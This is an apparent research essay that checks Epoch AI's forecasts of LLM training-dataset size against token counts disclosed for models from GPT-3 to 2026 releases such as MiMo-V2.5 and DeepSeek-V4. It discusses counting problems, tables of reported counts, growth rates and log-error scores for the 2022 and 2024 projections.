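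Their conclusion still holds for most models, but Motif's English figure is outside their range. At 5.5 bytes per word, that figure equals slightly more than one word per token, so the rule of 0.8 words per token would understate the amount of text by more than a fifth. If other developers adopt tokenizers of this kind, token counts will grow more slowly than the amount of text they represent.

### Repeated passes

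GPT-3 has at least three defensible dataset sizes: the 499 billion tokens in OpenAI's sources, the 300 billion processed in training, and the smaller number of distinct tokens used in that training.

Epoch AI's dataset size for GPT-3 doesn't follow its own definition. *Trends in training dataset sizes*, its 2022 survey, defines dataset size as the number of unique data points seen during training. For GPT-3 that has to be less than 300 billion tokens, or 225 billion words at the 0.75 words per token that Epoch AI then used. But the worked example in *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* adds up the tokens in all the sources and multiplies by 0.75 to get 374 billion words, the figure in the table. That total includes text that GPT-3 was never trained on. The compute figure in the same row implies about 295 billion training tokens, so the row's dataset size and compute figures refer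 to different amounts of text.

In 2020 developers had more text than they used, so the number of training tokens understated the size of their datasets. By 2026 many were using their best text several times, so the number overstated how much distinct text they used. The clearest account comes from a German consortium that trained Soofi S, an open model for German and English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources for each phase of training and the number of passes over each. The consortium left out web text of middling quality and made between two and six passes over the best web text and text written by models. It made 8.4 passes over one small collection of good German pages.

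In the first and longest phase, the team applied the multipliers to sources with about 16.35 trillion tokens to get a pool of 23.05 trillion, and trained on about 20 trillion of these. A second phase, on the best material, used 6.58 trillion tokens from a pool of 6.30 trillion, and a short third phase used another 0.10 trillion to teach the model to handle long documents. The total is 26.68 trillion, which the team rounds to a headline figure of 27 trillion.

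Adding up the pools would overstate the number of distinct tokens, because the second phase reuses sources from the first, usually for one more pass. The second phase also adds some new text, including a fresh crawl of German pages. A reasonable guess is somewhat more than 16 trillion distinct tokens, or around 60% of the reported count.

Even this guess combines counts that publishers made with different tokenizers, because Droste and colleagues took the size of each source in the first two phases from its public page. The figures for tokens used in training come from the number of training steps and are exact. A developer therefore usually knows exactly how many tokens the model processed but only roughly how many of them were unique. Soofi S is unusual because its developers published both figures.

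The same report also shows that developers' datasets overlap, so their token counts can't be added together to get the total amount of text in use. Most of the Soofi S data comes from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections. *Motif 3* puts the Nemotron share of its own dataset at about 70%, which would be nearly 9 trillion tokens. Soofi S, with a reported 27 trillion tokens, and Motif 3, with 12.5 trillion, appeared in the same year and were trained largely on the same pages.

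### Later stages and images

Developers increasingly start a new model from an old one, which makes it unclear where the count should begin. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the company started the next version from a copy of Kimi K2 taken near the end of that run, then trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text, images and video.

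Moonshot reports about 15 trillion tokens for Kimi K2.5. That figure covers only the added joint training run, and the finished model was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens. Moonshot also used 1 trillion tokens before the joint run to train the vision encoder, the component that turns images into a form the language model can read, and 0.7 trillion afterwards to extend the length of text the model can handle. Including these stages brings the total to 32.2 trillion. The vision encoder's tokens are the most debatable part of that total, because Moonshot trained the encoder before attaching it to the language model.

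Some of the second 15 trillion tokens must also be repeats of the first. Moonshot kept the general recipe of Kimi K2's data, added new text, gave more weight to programming, and limited the number of passes over each source, which would have been unnecessary if no text were repeated. So the number of distinct tokens behind Kimi K2.5 is between 15 and 31 trillion, and the published totals don't narrow that range much.

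Moonshot tested different mixtures on a fixed budget of tokens and got the best results with 10% visual tokens from the start. If it used the same share in Kimi K2.5's full run, about 1.5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens were visual. Excluding them would lower the total only modestly, but a visual token is a much less stable unit than a text token. Villalobos and colleagues found that image encoders often use hundreds of tokens for one picture, while another research group had estimated that a picture holds at least as much information as about three text tokens. Villalobos and colleagues chose an intermediate value of 30. The design of the encoder can change the count just as much. Kimi K2.5's encoder averages groups of up to four video frames, so a video yields a quarter as many tokens as it would if each frame were encoded separately.

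Kimi K2.5 does not set a record for training tokens under any of these counts. Even 32.2 trillion is below the 36 trillion that Epoch AI lists for Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025. The ambiguity would matter for the record if a developer did the same thing with a starting model already trained on more tokens.

### Text written by models

The forecasts compare datasets with a stock of human writing, but a growing share of the data is not human writing. Some of it is new text that a model wrote, such as questions with worked answers. Much of the rest is human text that a model has reworded or translated, which is harder to count.

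Moonshot reworded training text for Kimi K2 because good text was scarce. A model rewrote factual documents in various styles and from various points of view, handling long ones a section at a time, and an automatic check compared each new version with the original. Moonshot also had mathematics documents rewritten as study notes and translated others into English. It tested rewording on an early version of Kimi K2 with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over one reworded version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten reworded versions.

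That experiment replaces repetition with rewording, which increases the count of distinct tokens. Ten passes over a 1,000-token article add 1,000 tokens to the dataset size, while ten rewordings add 10,000, although the facts all come from the same 1,000 tokens of human writing. In the actual training run, Moonshot reworded each collection at most twice. Moonshot breaks down the 15.5 trillion tokens only by subject (web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge), so the reworded share is unknown.

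The training data for Soofi S combines reworded and repeated text. Its developers used a largely synthetic collection of scientific and reasoning text five times, which turned about 270 billion tokens into 1.35 trillion. They also used machine translations of English pages, because there is far less good German text than English. These translations add new tokens to the count but no information beyond what the English pages contain.

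Whether to include synthetic text in a token count depends on whether the count is being used to test the forecast of dataset growth or the forecast of when human text will run out. Synthetic tokens make a dataset larger, but they don't bring the exhaustion date closer unless a model produced them by rewording human text. There is also no fixed stock of synthetic text to run out. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is more than any training dataset contained at the time.

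### A rule for scoring the forecasts

It is better to use the number of pretraining tokens that the developer reports, in the developer's own tokenizer, than to adjust every count to a common standard of distinct, human-written text tokens. Few developers publish enough to make that adjustment, so it would lower the counts for the most open developers and leave the rest unchanged. Counts that include images, repeated passes or synthetic text should carry a flag. Outside estimates don't count, nor do tokens from later training that turns the model into an assistant. For a model that continues training from an earlier one, the score uses the figure reported for the new training, with the combined total noted beside it.

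The size of each problem is easiest to judge as time on the 2024 trend line, which rises 2.4 times a year.

| Counting problem | Example | Factor | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words listed as tokens | DBRX | 1.33 | 4 months |
| Different tokenizer | Motif 3 | 1.2 | 2 to 3 months |
| Repeated passes | Soofi S, first phase | 1.4 | 5 months |
| Earlier training left out | Kimi K2.5 | 2.0 | 10 months |

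Repetition, images and synthetic text all make a reported count larger than the number of distinct human tokens behind it. When a reported count falls below a forecast line, a stricter count would usually fall further below, so the shortfall is real. A count slightly above the line is weaker evidence that the forecast was met, because repeated passes alone could have put it there. But efficient tokenizers and uncounted earlier training make the reported count smaller, so a shortfall of less than a factor of two needs to be checked for both.

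The conversion for the 2022 curve stays at 0.8 words per token. Using Epoch AI's older ratio of 0.75 would raise every point on the curve by 7%.

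## Token counts disclosed from 2020 to 2026

Between May 2020 and November 2026, developers published token counts for dozens of large models in papers, launch posts and model cards. Epoch AI's data page gathers most of the counts up to August 2025, though some entries need converting from words to tokens and a few need replacing. It lists LLaMA-65B at 1.3 trillion tokens, but Meta reported 1.4 trillion, which matches the compute in the same row. The entry for Google's LaMDA is harder to resolve because the listed 1.6 trillion refers to the text Google collected, while the listed compute would train a model with LaMDA's 137 billion parameters on only about 440 billion tokens.

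Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), which quotes developers on their own token counts, lists the count for Grok-1, an early xAI model, as undisclosed. Epoch AI's figure of 6.2 trillion tokens for the model is an estimate, so it doesn't belong in a record of disclosed counts.

Where the table gives two parameter figures, the second is the active parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model. The last column shows which token counts include images, audio, repeated text or synthetic text. It includes only what developers disclosed, so an empty cell doesn't mean the dataset had none of these.

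| Model | Date | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Tokens reported (trillions) | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 | 0.30 | repetition |
| mT5-XXL | Oct 2020 | 13 | 1.0 | |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | 280 | 0.30 | |
| ST-MoE | Feb 2022 | 269 / 32 | 1.5 | |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | 70 | 1.4 | |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | 540 | 0.78 | |
| LLaMA-65B | Feb 2023 | 65 | 1.4 | repetition |
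| Falcon-40B | Mar 2023 | 40 | 1.0 | |
| Llama 2-70B | Jul 2023 | 70 | 2.0 | |
| Falcon-180B | Sep 2023 | 180 | 3.5 | |
| Nemotron-3-8B | Nov 2023 | 8 | 3.8 | |
| Qwen-72B | Nov 2023 | 72 | 3.0 | |
| DeepSeek LLM | Jan 2024 | 67 | 2.0 | |
| DBRX | Mar 2024 | 132 / 36 | 12 | |
| Llama 3-70B | Apr 2024 | 70 | 15 | |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 / 21 | 8.1 | |
| Qwen2-72B | Jun 2024 | 72 | 7 | |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Jun 2024 | 340 | 9 | |
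| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 72 | 18 | synthetic |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 / 37 | 14.8 | |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 109 / 17 | 40 | images |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 400 / 17 | 22 | images |
| Qwen3-235B | Apr 2025 | 235 / 22 | 36 | synthetic |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1,000 / 32 | 15.5 | synthetic |
| GLM-4.5 | Aug 2025 | 355 / 32 | 23 | |
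| Kimi K2.5 | Feb 2026 | 1,000 / 32 | 15, on top of Kimi K2 | images, repetition |
| Trinity Large | Feb 2026 | 400 / 13 | 17 | synthetic |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744 / 40 | 28.5 | |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mar 2026 | 120 / 12 | 25 | synthetic |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Apr 2026 | 310 / 15 | 48 | images, audio |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Apr 2026 | 1,020 / 42 | 27 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Spring 2026 | 284 / 13 | 32 | |
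| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Spring 2026 | 1,600 / 49 | 33 | |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | May 2026 | 8.3 / 1.5 | 38 | |
| MiniMax-M2 | May 2026 | 230 / 9.8 | 29.2 | |
| MiniMax M3 | Jun 2026 | 428 / 22 | no clear count | images |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Jun 2026 | 1,000 / 35 | 30 | human text only |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Jun 2026 | 550 / 55 | 20 | synthetic |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2,800 / 104 | none at launch | images |
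| A.X K2 | Aug 2026 | – | 8.2 | repetition, synthetic |
| Motif 3 | Aug 2026 | – | 12.5 | |
| LLM-jp-4 32B | Oct 2026 | 32 / 3.8 | 10.5 | |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | Nov 2026 | 0.9 | 5.0 | |
| Soofi S | 2026 | – | 27 | repetition, synthetic |

### From 300 billion to 40 trillion

The disclosed maximum is the largest count that any developer had published for a released model by a given date. GPT-3 held the maximum until October 2020, when Google trained mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens. The maximum only doubled over the next 33 months, reaching 1.5 trillion with ST-MoE, another Google model, in February 2022 and 2 trillion with Llama 2 in July 2023.

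DeepMind's Chinchilla changed how developers thought about data, but it never held the record for the largest disclosed token count, because Google had published a slightly larger one for ST-MoE six weeks earlier. The change also took time to show up in new models. A week after the Chinchilla paper, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter. A run of that size takes months to plan and carry out, so Google had presumably settled the ratio long before the paper appeared.

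The Falcon models, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, show token counts growing faster. The institute trained Falcon-40B on a trillion tokens in March 2023 and Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion six months later. NVIDIA slightly exceeded that in November with a much smaller model, Nemotron-3-8B. (Epoch AI also lists 4 trillion for Amazon's Titan, which would barely change the record.) In March 2024, Databricks trained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens, more than three times the previous record. Three weeks later, Meta raised the figure to 15 trillion with Llama 3, and Alibaba raised it to 18 trillion with Qwen2.5 in September.

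Llama 4, from April 2025, is the entry that most needs checking. Epoch AI lists all three Llama 4 models at 30 trillion tokens, which was Meta's figure for the training mixture as a whole. The compute figures in the same list tell them apart. Scout and Maverick both have 17 billion active parameters, so dividing compute by six times that number gives

Scout: 4.1 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 17 × 10⁹) ≈ 40 trillion tokens,

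Maverick: 2.2 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 17 × 10⁹) ≈ 22 trillion tokens.

Meta's model card lists the same counts. The same calculation gives 30 trillion tokens for Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters, but Meta only previewed that model, so it can't count as a record among released models.

Scout's 40 trillion tokens is therefore the largest count disclosed in 2025, ahead of 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, although most comparisons would put Qwen3 first because they use the rounded figure of 30 trillion for Scout. Which model ranks first also depends on the unit, because Scout's total includes images and video, while Qwen3's is all text, including trillions of tokens that Alibaba generated with earlier Qwen models. Qwen3 is the better comparison for a forecast about text datasets, but it is sensible to keep both series.

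### Counts above 36 trillion in 2026

DeepSeek-V4, the most closely watched open model of spring 2026, was trained on slightly fewer tokens than Qwen3. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 32 trillion for the smaller Flash model and 33 trillion for Pro. Two less prominent models exceeded Qwen3's total. Without them, the disclosed maximum would have stayed the same for a year.

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, released MiMo-V2.5 in April 2026 and reported training it on 48 trillion tokens. The model takes in text, images, video and audio. Its five training stages were text pretraining, a short warm-up of the parts that connect the image and audio encoders to the language model, large-scale multimodal pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning. The last two stages train the model to be an assistant, so their tokens should be subtracted from the total.

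MiMo-V2.5 probably holds the record for total training tokens, but probably not for text tokens. Xiaomi's model card, *MiMo-V2.5*, describes the 48 trillion as a total for training and doesn't divide it between the stages. The two assistant stages would have to account for more than 8 trillion tokens to bring the rest below Scout's 40 trillion, which seems unlikely because developers normally use far less text for fine-tuning than for pretraining. The text share is much less certain. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives 27 trillion tokens for the larger model in the same release. If the text stage of MiMo-V2.5 used about as many, the remaining 21 trillion tokens would be mostly multimodal, and the text count would be lower than Qwen3's.

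*LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, the card for a text-only model that the American company Liquid AI released in May 2026, lists a "training budget" of 38 trillion tokens, the record for text-only models. The model is small enough to run on a laptop. The card does not break the budget down by stage either, and this record is less secure than Xiaomi's because the margin over Qwen3 is only 2 trillion tokens. The model uses 1.5 billion parameters per token, so the compute formula gives a total of 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than OpenAI used six years earlier to train GPT-3 on 1/127 as many tokens.

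In June 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax gave a larger figure than any of these when it launched its M3 model. It said it had rebuilt its pipeline for documents that mix text with images and was now "able to scale the training data to the order of 100 trillion tokens". Its product page similarly describes a pipeline "rebuilt to scale pretraining data to 100T+". Both statements describe how much data the pipeline can supply, without specifying how much MiniMax used to train M3.

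Others have read this as a token count. On its developer blog, NVIDIA said M3 was trained on about 100 trillion interleaved tokens, but its catalogue entry for the model (NVIDIA, 2026) lists the sizes of the text and image training data as undisclosed. The catalogue entry is more reliable, because the blog post appears to paraphrase MiniMax's launch announcement and adds no separate evidence.

The compute required doesn't rule out the possibility that MiniMax trained M3 on 100 trillion tokens. Because M3 has about 22 billion active parameters, the run would have taken 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a third of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B in 2024. But 100 trillion tokens would be a large increase from the 29.2 trillion that *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports for the previous generation. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), which covers the attention design used in M3, reports experiments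 with 109-billion-parameter models trained on 3 trillion tokens each, but these don't indicate how many tokens M3 was trained on. For now, M3 is not listed as the record holder for training-set size, although it may be.

### How fast the disclosed maximum grew

The largest disclosed token count, including both text and images, rose 160-fold between GPT-3 and MiMo-V2.5, an average of 0.37 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.4, per year. Growth in most individual periods was far from that average.

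| Period | Start (trillions) | End (trillions) | Increase | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to July 2023 | GPT-3, 0.30 | Llama 2, 2.0 | 6.7× | 0.26 |
| July 2023 to April 2024 | Llama 2, 2.0 | Llama 3, 15 | 7.5× | 1.16 |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Llama 3, 15 | Llama 4 Scout, 40 | 2.7× | 0.44 |
| April 2025 to April 2026 | Llama 4 Scout, 40 | MiMo-V2.5, 48 | 1.2× | 0.08 |
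| Whole series | GPT-3, 0.30 | MiMo-V2.5, 48 | 160× | 0.37 |

The last row shows growth of 2.2 orders of magnitude, 1.3 of which came in the 21 months between Llama 2 and Llama 4. Growth was slow before and after that period, so a straight line through the endpoints fits the series badly. The average falls to 0.31 orders of magnitude a year if the series starts from mT5 instead of GPT-3, and rises to 0.44 if it stops at Llama 4 Scout. No higher clear count has appeared since April, and carrying the 48 trillion tokens forward to December 2026 gives an average of 0.34.

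The recent slowdown is sharper for text alone. The largest text count rose 120-fold from GPT-3 to Qwen3 in just under five years, or 0.42 orders of magnitude a year. It rose by 6% over the next thirteen months, from Qwen3 to LFM2.5-8B-A1B. Xiaomi has not published how many of MiMo-V2.5's training tokens are text, and a figure above 38 trillion would raise the largest count.

The slowdown also depends on leaving out M3. If MiniMax did use 100 trillion tokens, the record rose 2.5-fold in the fourteen months after Scout, or 0.34 orders of magnitude a year, which is close to the average of 0.42 from GPT-3 to M3. Without M3, growth nearly stopped. The result therefore depends on how one ambiguous sentence in a launch post is read, which is a weakness of any measure that uses only the maximum.

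### Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek

Comparing models from the same developer avoids part of this problem, because a developer usually counts tokens similarly across its models. Three model families have enough published counts to compare.

| Family | First count (trillions) | Latest count (trillions) | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.4, February 2023 | 40, April 2025 | 29× | 4.9× |
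| Qwen | 3, November 2023 | 36, April 2025 | 12× | 5.8× |
| DeepSeek | 2, January 2024 | 33, spring 2026 | 16.5× | 3.4× |

All three families grew faster than the disclosed maximum did over the whole series, mostly because of the dates they cover. Each family began in 2023 or January 2024, at the start or in the middle of the burst, and two of the three histories end in April 2025. Between Llama 2 and Llama 4, the maximum grew by a factor of 5.7 a year, about as fast as the Qwen family.

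Meta's training token count rose by only 40% from LLaMA to Llama 2, then grew 7.5-fold from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about the same amount of text as the 70-billion one, although the model is nearly six times larger. The two Llama 4 models released a year after Llama 3 differ in their counts. Maverick, the larger one, was trained on less than 1.5 times as many tokens as Llama 3, and Scout on 2.7 times as many, so the growth rate for that year depends on which model is treated as Llama 3's successor.

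Alibaba's token counts grew the most steadily, from 3 trillion for Qwen-72B to 7 trillion for Qwen2, 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. Each generation had between 2 and 2.6 times as many tokens as the one before. The releases were unevenly spaced, with three months between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 and seven between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Qwen held the record for disclosed text tokens for a year, but Alibaba does not appear to have published a count for any of the later general-purpose models, from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8. Some outside lists repeat the 36 trillion figure for these newer models, which makes it look as if the data had stopped growing, but there is no evidence of whether it did.

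DeepSeek is the only one of the three with counts from both before and after 2025, so it provides the best evidence of a slowdown within a single company. Its first large model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, DeepSeek-V2 on 8.1 trillion four months later, and DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion by the end of 2024, a 7.4-fold increase in about a year. V4-Pro followed about sixteen months after V3 and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, 2.2 times as many, which is growth of roughly 1.8 times a year.

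Most of DeepSeek's extra compute went to additional data, even at that slower growth rate. Active parameters rose by about a third, from 37 billion in V3 to 49 billion in V4-Pro, while the token count more than doubled. By the usual formula, training compute rose about threefold. At the V3-to-V4-Pro rate, a tenfold increase in data would take about four years, compared with little more than one year at the rate of the first three models.

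Increases were also smaller in other model families. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, went from 23 trillion tokens for GLM-4.5 to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5 half a year later. NVIDIA trained its largest model of 2024, Nemotron-4 340B, on 9 trillion tokens and its largest of 2026 on 20 trillion, growth by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If the training behind Kimi K2.5 counts as a single run, Moonshot is the exception, with its total doubling in seven months.

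### The range of counts at each date

A record token count reflects one developer's choice, and other models from the same period used far fewer tokens. In early 2022, Microsoft and NVIDIA's 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model used 270 billion training tokens, while ST-MoE used 1.5 trillion, more than five times as many. Token counts for large general-purpose models from 2025 were proportionally closer. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, LG's EXAONE 4.0 and Kimi K2 were at the low end with between 13 and 16 trillion tokens each, compared with 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

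The range widened again in 2026. The table has counts for seventeen models that year, ranging from 5 trillion to 48 trillion tokens, with a median of 27 trillion. The median is probably somewhat high, because the sample isn't random and a search for large counts will find more of them.

Several of the lower counts come from national or regional projects. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, gives about 8.2 trillion tokens. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from Japan, gives 10.5 trillion for each of two models, a dense model with 8.6 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 3.8 billion active parameters. Both were trained on 6.3 trillion tokens of broad text, then 4.2 trillion with more mathematics and code. The team evidently chose the data first and did not adjust the amount to each model's size. *Motif 3*, also Korean, gives 12.5 trillion, though this count understates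 the amount of text because the model uses an unusual tokenizer.

NVIDIA's tests show that a developer could be competitive in mid-2026 with well under half of the largest disclosed token count. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion total parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The model performed about as well overall as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 on a mix of coding, agent and reasoning tasks. The GLM-5 generation had 28.5 trillion tokens, and the training behind the Kimi models comes to roughly 30 trillion. The tests can't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because they are NVIDIA's own comparisons and all of the models also went through heavy later training.

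NVIDIA also used less text for Ultra than for Nemotron 3 Super, a model with less than a quarter as many active parameters. The same reversal appears elsewhere. Xiaomi gave its smaller MiMo-V2.5 model 48 trillion tokens and the larger one 27 trillion, and Meta gave Scout nearly twice as many as Maverick. DeepSeek, with 32 and 33 trillion, kept its two models level. Small models can hold the record because each token costs less to process. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, gives 5.03 trillion pretraining tokens for the smallest, which has 0.9 billion. That is the lowest count from 2026 in the table, and it still amounts to about 5,700 tokens per parameter. (Its small vocabulary also raises the count somewhat.)

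Training datasets differ in composition as well as size. For MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model released in June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) used 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human writing. It chose not to use synthetic data in pretraining and tried to filter out AI-generated pages. This is the largest count in the table for which the developer says people wrote the text, although the filter can't have caught everything and the count may include repeated passes over the same data.

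The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion training tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the American startup Arcee. VentureBeat reported that the company used more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data. If all of that went into the pretraining run, nearly half of the tokens are synthetic and at most 9 trillion are human-written. MAI-Thinking-1's reported token count is 1.8 times that of Trinity Large, but its human-written count would then be at least 3.3 times as large.

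NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety and then 5 trillion chosen for quality. Since its previous model, the company had collected 173 billion tokens of new code from GitHub, equal to less than 1% of the 20 trillion total. Much of the other new material was synthetic, including questions and answers modelled on the training portions of public datasets, and exercises built from legal texts. A.X K2's developers also mixed in text formatted as instructions and answers towards the end of pretraining. Developers used to add such text only after pretraining, and as they move it earlier, it becomes harder to tell which tokens belong in a pretraining count.

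### Models without a published count

Some of the most important models of 2026 are missing from the series because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no token counts for their leading closed models. Google and Mistral AI also do not appear to have given counts for the Gemma 4 family and Mistral Large 4, even though they released the models' parameters.

Kimi K3 matters most for the record. Moonshot's launch post, Kimi (2026), introduced it in July as the largest open model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters, but gave no token count. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters but no token count either. Moonshot said a technical report would give details of the training. At Kimi K2's ratio of about 480 tokens per active parameter, K3 would have been trained on about 50 trillion tokens, slightly more than MiMo-V2.5. This estimate is a reason to look for a published count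 but can't replace one, because Moonshot may well have chosen a lower ratio, as NVIDIA and Xiaomi did for their largest models.

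## How far the projections missed

Epoch AI's 2022 growth projection was too low at every date from 2024 to 2026. Its 2024 projection was roughly right in the spring of 2025 but too high by December 2026. The size of the December error depends on the projection's starting month, which the paper doesn't specify. The предicted exhaustion dates have to be judged separately, and the 2022 date was surprisingly accurate for a forecast with so many errors.

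Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open model, Inkling, on 16 July 2026 (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. The mid-2026 model card for *LongCat-2.0*, a language model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, reports more than 35 trillion training tokens.

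Inkling's count makes the record more secure, though neither count is a record. Xiaomi's 48 trillion tokens for MiMo-V2.5 include the stages that turn the model into an assistant. Thinking Machines used 45 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, for Inkling's pretraining alone, according to The Decoder. If Xiaomi's last two stages took more than 3 trillion tokens, Inkling holds the record for pretraining. Using 45 trillion instead of 48 trillion changes the scores below by only 0.03 orders of magnitude.

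### Measures of error

The simplest score is the ratio of the disclosed count to the projected one. Ratios are awkward when some misses are high and others low, because a forecast three times too low scores 3 and a forecast three times too high scores 0.33. Their logarithms are +0.48 and −0.48, which makes the two misses equal in size. So

log error = log₁₀(disclosed count / projected count).

Dividing the log error by a projection line's yearly growth gives the error in years. The 2024 line rises 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, so an error of −0.38 means that disclosed datasets are a year behind the projection. The 2022 line rises more slowly, so the same error means they are 20 months behind.

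A line can also pass through the right value by starting too high and rising too slowly. To catch that, the growth rate needs its own score:

later log error = starting log error + (actual growth − projected growth) × years.

Both forecasts included an interval for the growth rate, and its slow and fast ends give a low and a high projection for any date. A count outside that range is a clearer miss than one inside it. Both projections start from the same level, so the range does not account for error in that level. Villalobos and colleagues also treated the 2024 starting level as uncertain, so their full distribution is wider than the ranges used here.

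The last comparison is with a forecast of no change, which assumes the record stays where it was on the day of publication. A growth curve has to be more accurate than this forecast to be useful.

All of these measures rest on very little data. After the 2024 forecast appeared, the disclosed maximum rose only three times, with Qwen2.5, Llama 4 Scout and MiMo-V2.5. The largest text count also rose three times, with Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and LFM2.5-8B-A1B. Scores at different dates can depend on the same model, because a record stands until a larger count replaces it. Qwen3, for example, supplies the text record for both April 2025 and April 2026. Models from different companies can also share most of their data, as several that use NVIDIA's Nemotron collections do. Microsoft AI, by contrast, used no open-source training datasets for MAI-Thinking-1 and processed every source itself.

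With so few data points, the log error of one projection is a poor guide to the size of the next miss. The range test can't show whether 95% intervals contain the actual value about 95% of the time, because that would take dozens of separate outcomes. Growth rates are somewhat more informative because an error in the starting level doesn't affect them, but one large release can change them a great deal. The comparison with no change shows only whether a projected curve was more accurate than assuming dataset sizes would stay the same over that period.

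Going by the estimate in *Motif 3*, the choice of tokenizer alone can change a token count by about 0.08 orders of magnitude, so it is reasonable to treat any log error within 0.1 of zero as a hit.

### The 2022 curve

The scores for the 2022 line leave out its ceiling and use 0.8 words per token. All counts are in trillions of tokens.

| Date | 2022 line | Range from growth interval | Largest text count | Log error | Largest count of any kind | Log error |
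|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 5.5 | 4.5–7.6 | 15 | +0.44 | 15 | +0.44 |
| April 2025 | 9.3 | 6.8–16 | 36 | +0.59 | 40 | +0.63 |
| April 2026 | 16 | 10–34 | 36 | +0.36 | 48 | +0.48 |
| December 2026 | 22 | 13–55 | 38 | +0.23 | 48 | +0.33 |

After eighteen months, Llama 3's training dataset was already 2.7 times the projected size. A year later, Qwen3's was 3.9 times the projected size, and its 36 trillion tokens were more than double the 16 trillion at the top of the projected range. The projection doesn't reach 36 trillion until about November 2027, more than two and a half years after Qwen3.

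The gap then narrowed. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 33 trillion tokens for the Pro model, which is 2.1 times the line's value for April 2026 and just inside the range. The two records were still above the range, Qwen3 narrowly and MiMo-V2.5 clearly. (With Epoch AI's older ratio of 0.75 words per token, the top of the range rises to 36 trillion, which equals Qwen3's total.) By December the range had widened to between 13 and 55 trillion, which includes both records.

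The forecast had not improved in the meantime. Developers had mostly stopped publishing much larger counts, while the projected size kept growing by a factor of 1.7 a year. If nobody discloses a larger text dataset, the projection will reach the current record around December 2027.

The log errors also understate how badly the 2022 forecast misjudged growth, because the line started too high. It began at 2.5 trillion tokens in October 2022, when the largest count in the disclosed series was 1.5 trillion, for Google's ST-MoE. That is a starting error of −0.22. By April 2024 the record had grown tenfold, or 0.67 orders of magnitude a year against a projected 0.23, and

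−0.22 + (0.67 − 0.23) × 1.5 = +0.44.

Over the whole period to December 2026, the record size for text datasets grew by 0.34 orders of magnitude a year, and the record for any kind of data grew by 0.36. Both rates are slightly above 0.32, the upper end of the forecast's growth interval, although the December records themselves fall within the forecast range. The growth rate is a better test of whether datasets grew as projected, because the high starting point doesn't affect it.

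The line was a poor forecast, but it was much better than assuming no growth. A forecast that the record would stay at 1.5 trillion would have had a log error of +1.00 in April 2024 and +1.38 in April 2025, more than twice the line's error on both dates.

Applying the published ceiling of about 11 trillion tokens makes the later scores worse. For April 2026, the error rises from +0.36 to +0.51 for text and from +0.48 to +0.63 for all kinds of data.

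### The 2024 curve

Llama 3 can't be used to test the 2024 forecast, because Villalobos and colleagues already knew its token count and cited it in support of their starting level. The first new record after that was Qwen2.5, which reached 18 trillion tokens in September 2024. A forecast line that starts from 10 trillion on 1 January 2024 reaches 19 trillion by then, so the forecast was close at first.

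The next table gives that line and a second one that starts on 6 June 2024, the day Epoch AI announced the forecast. The April values are for the end of the month.

| Trillions of tokens | April 2025 | April 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from January 2024 | 32 | 77 | 130 |
| Range from growth interval | 23–43 | 42–131 | 62–254 |
| Line from June 2024 | 22 | 53 | 89 |
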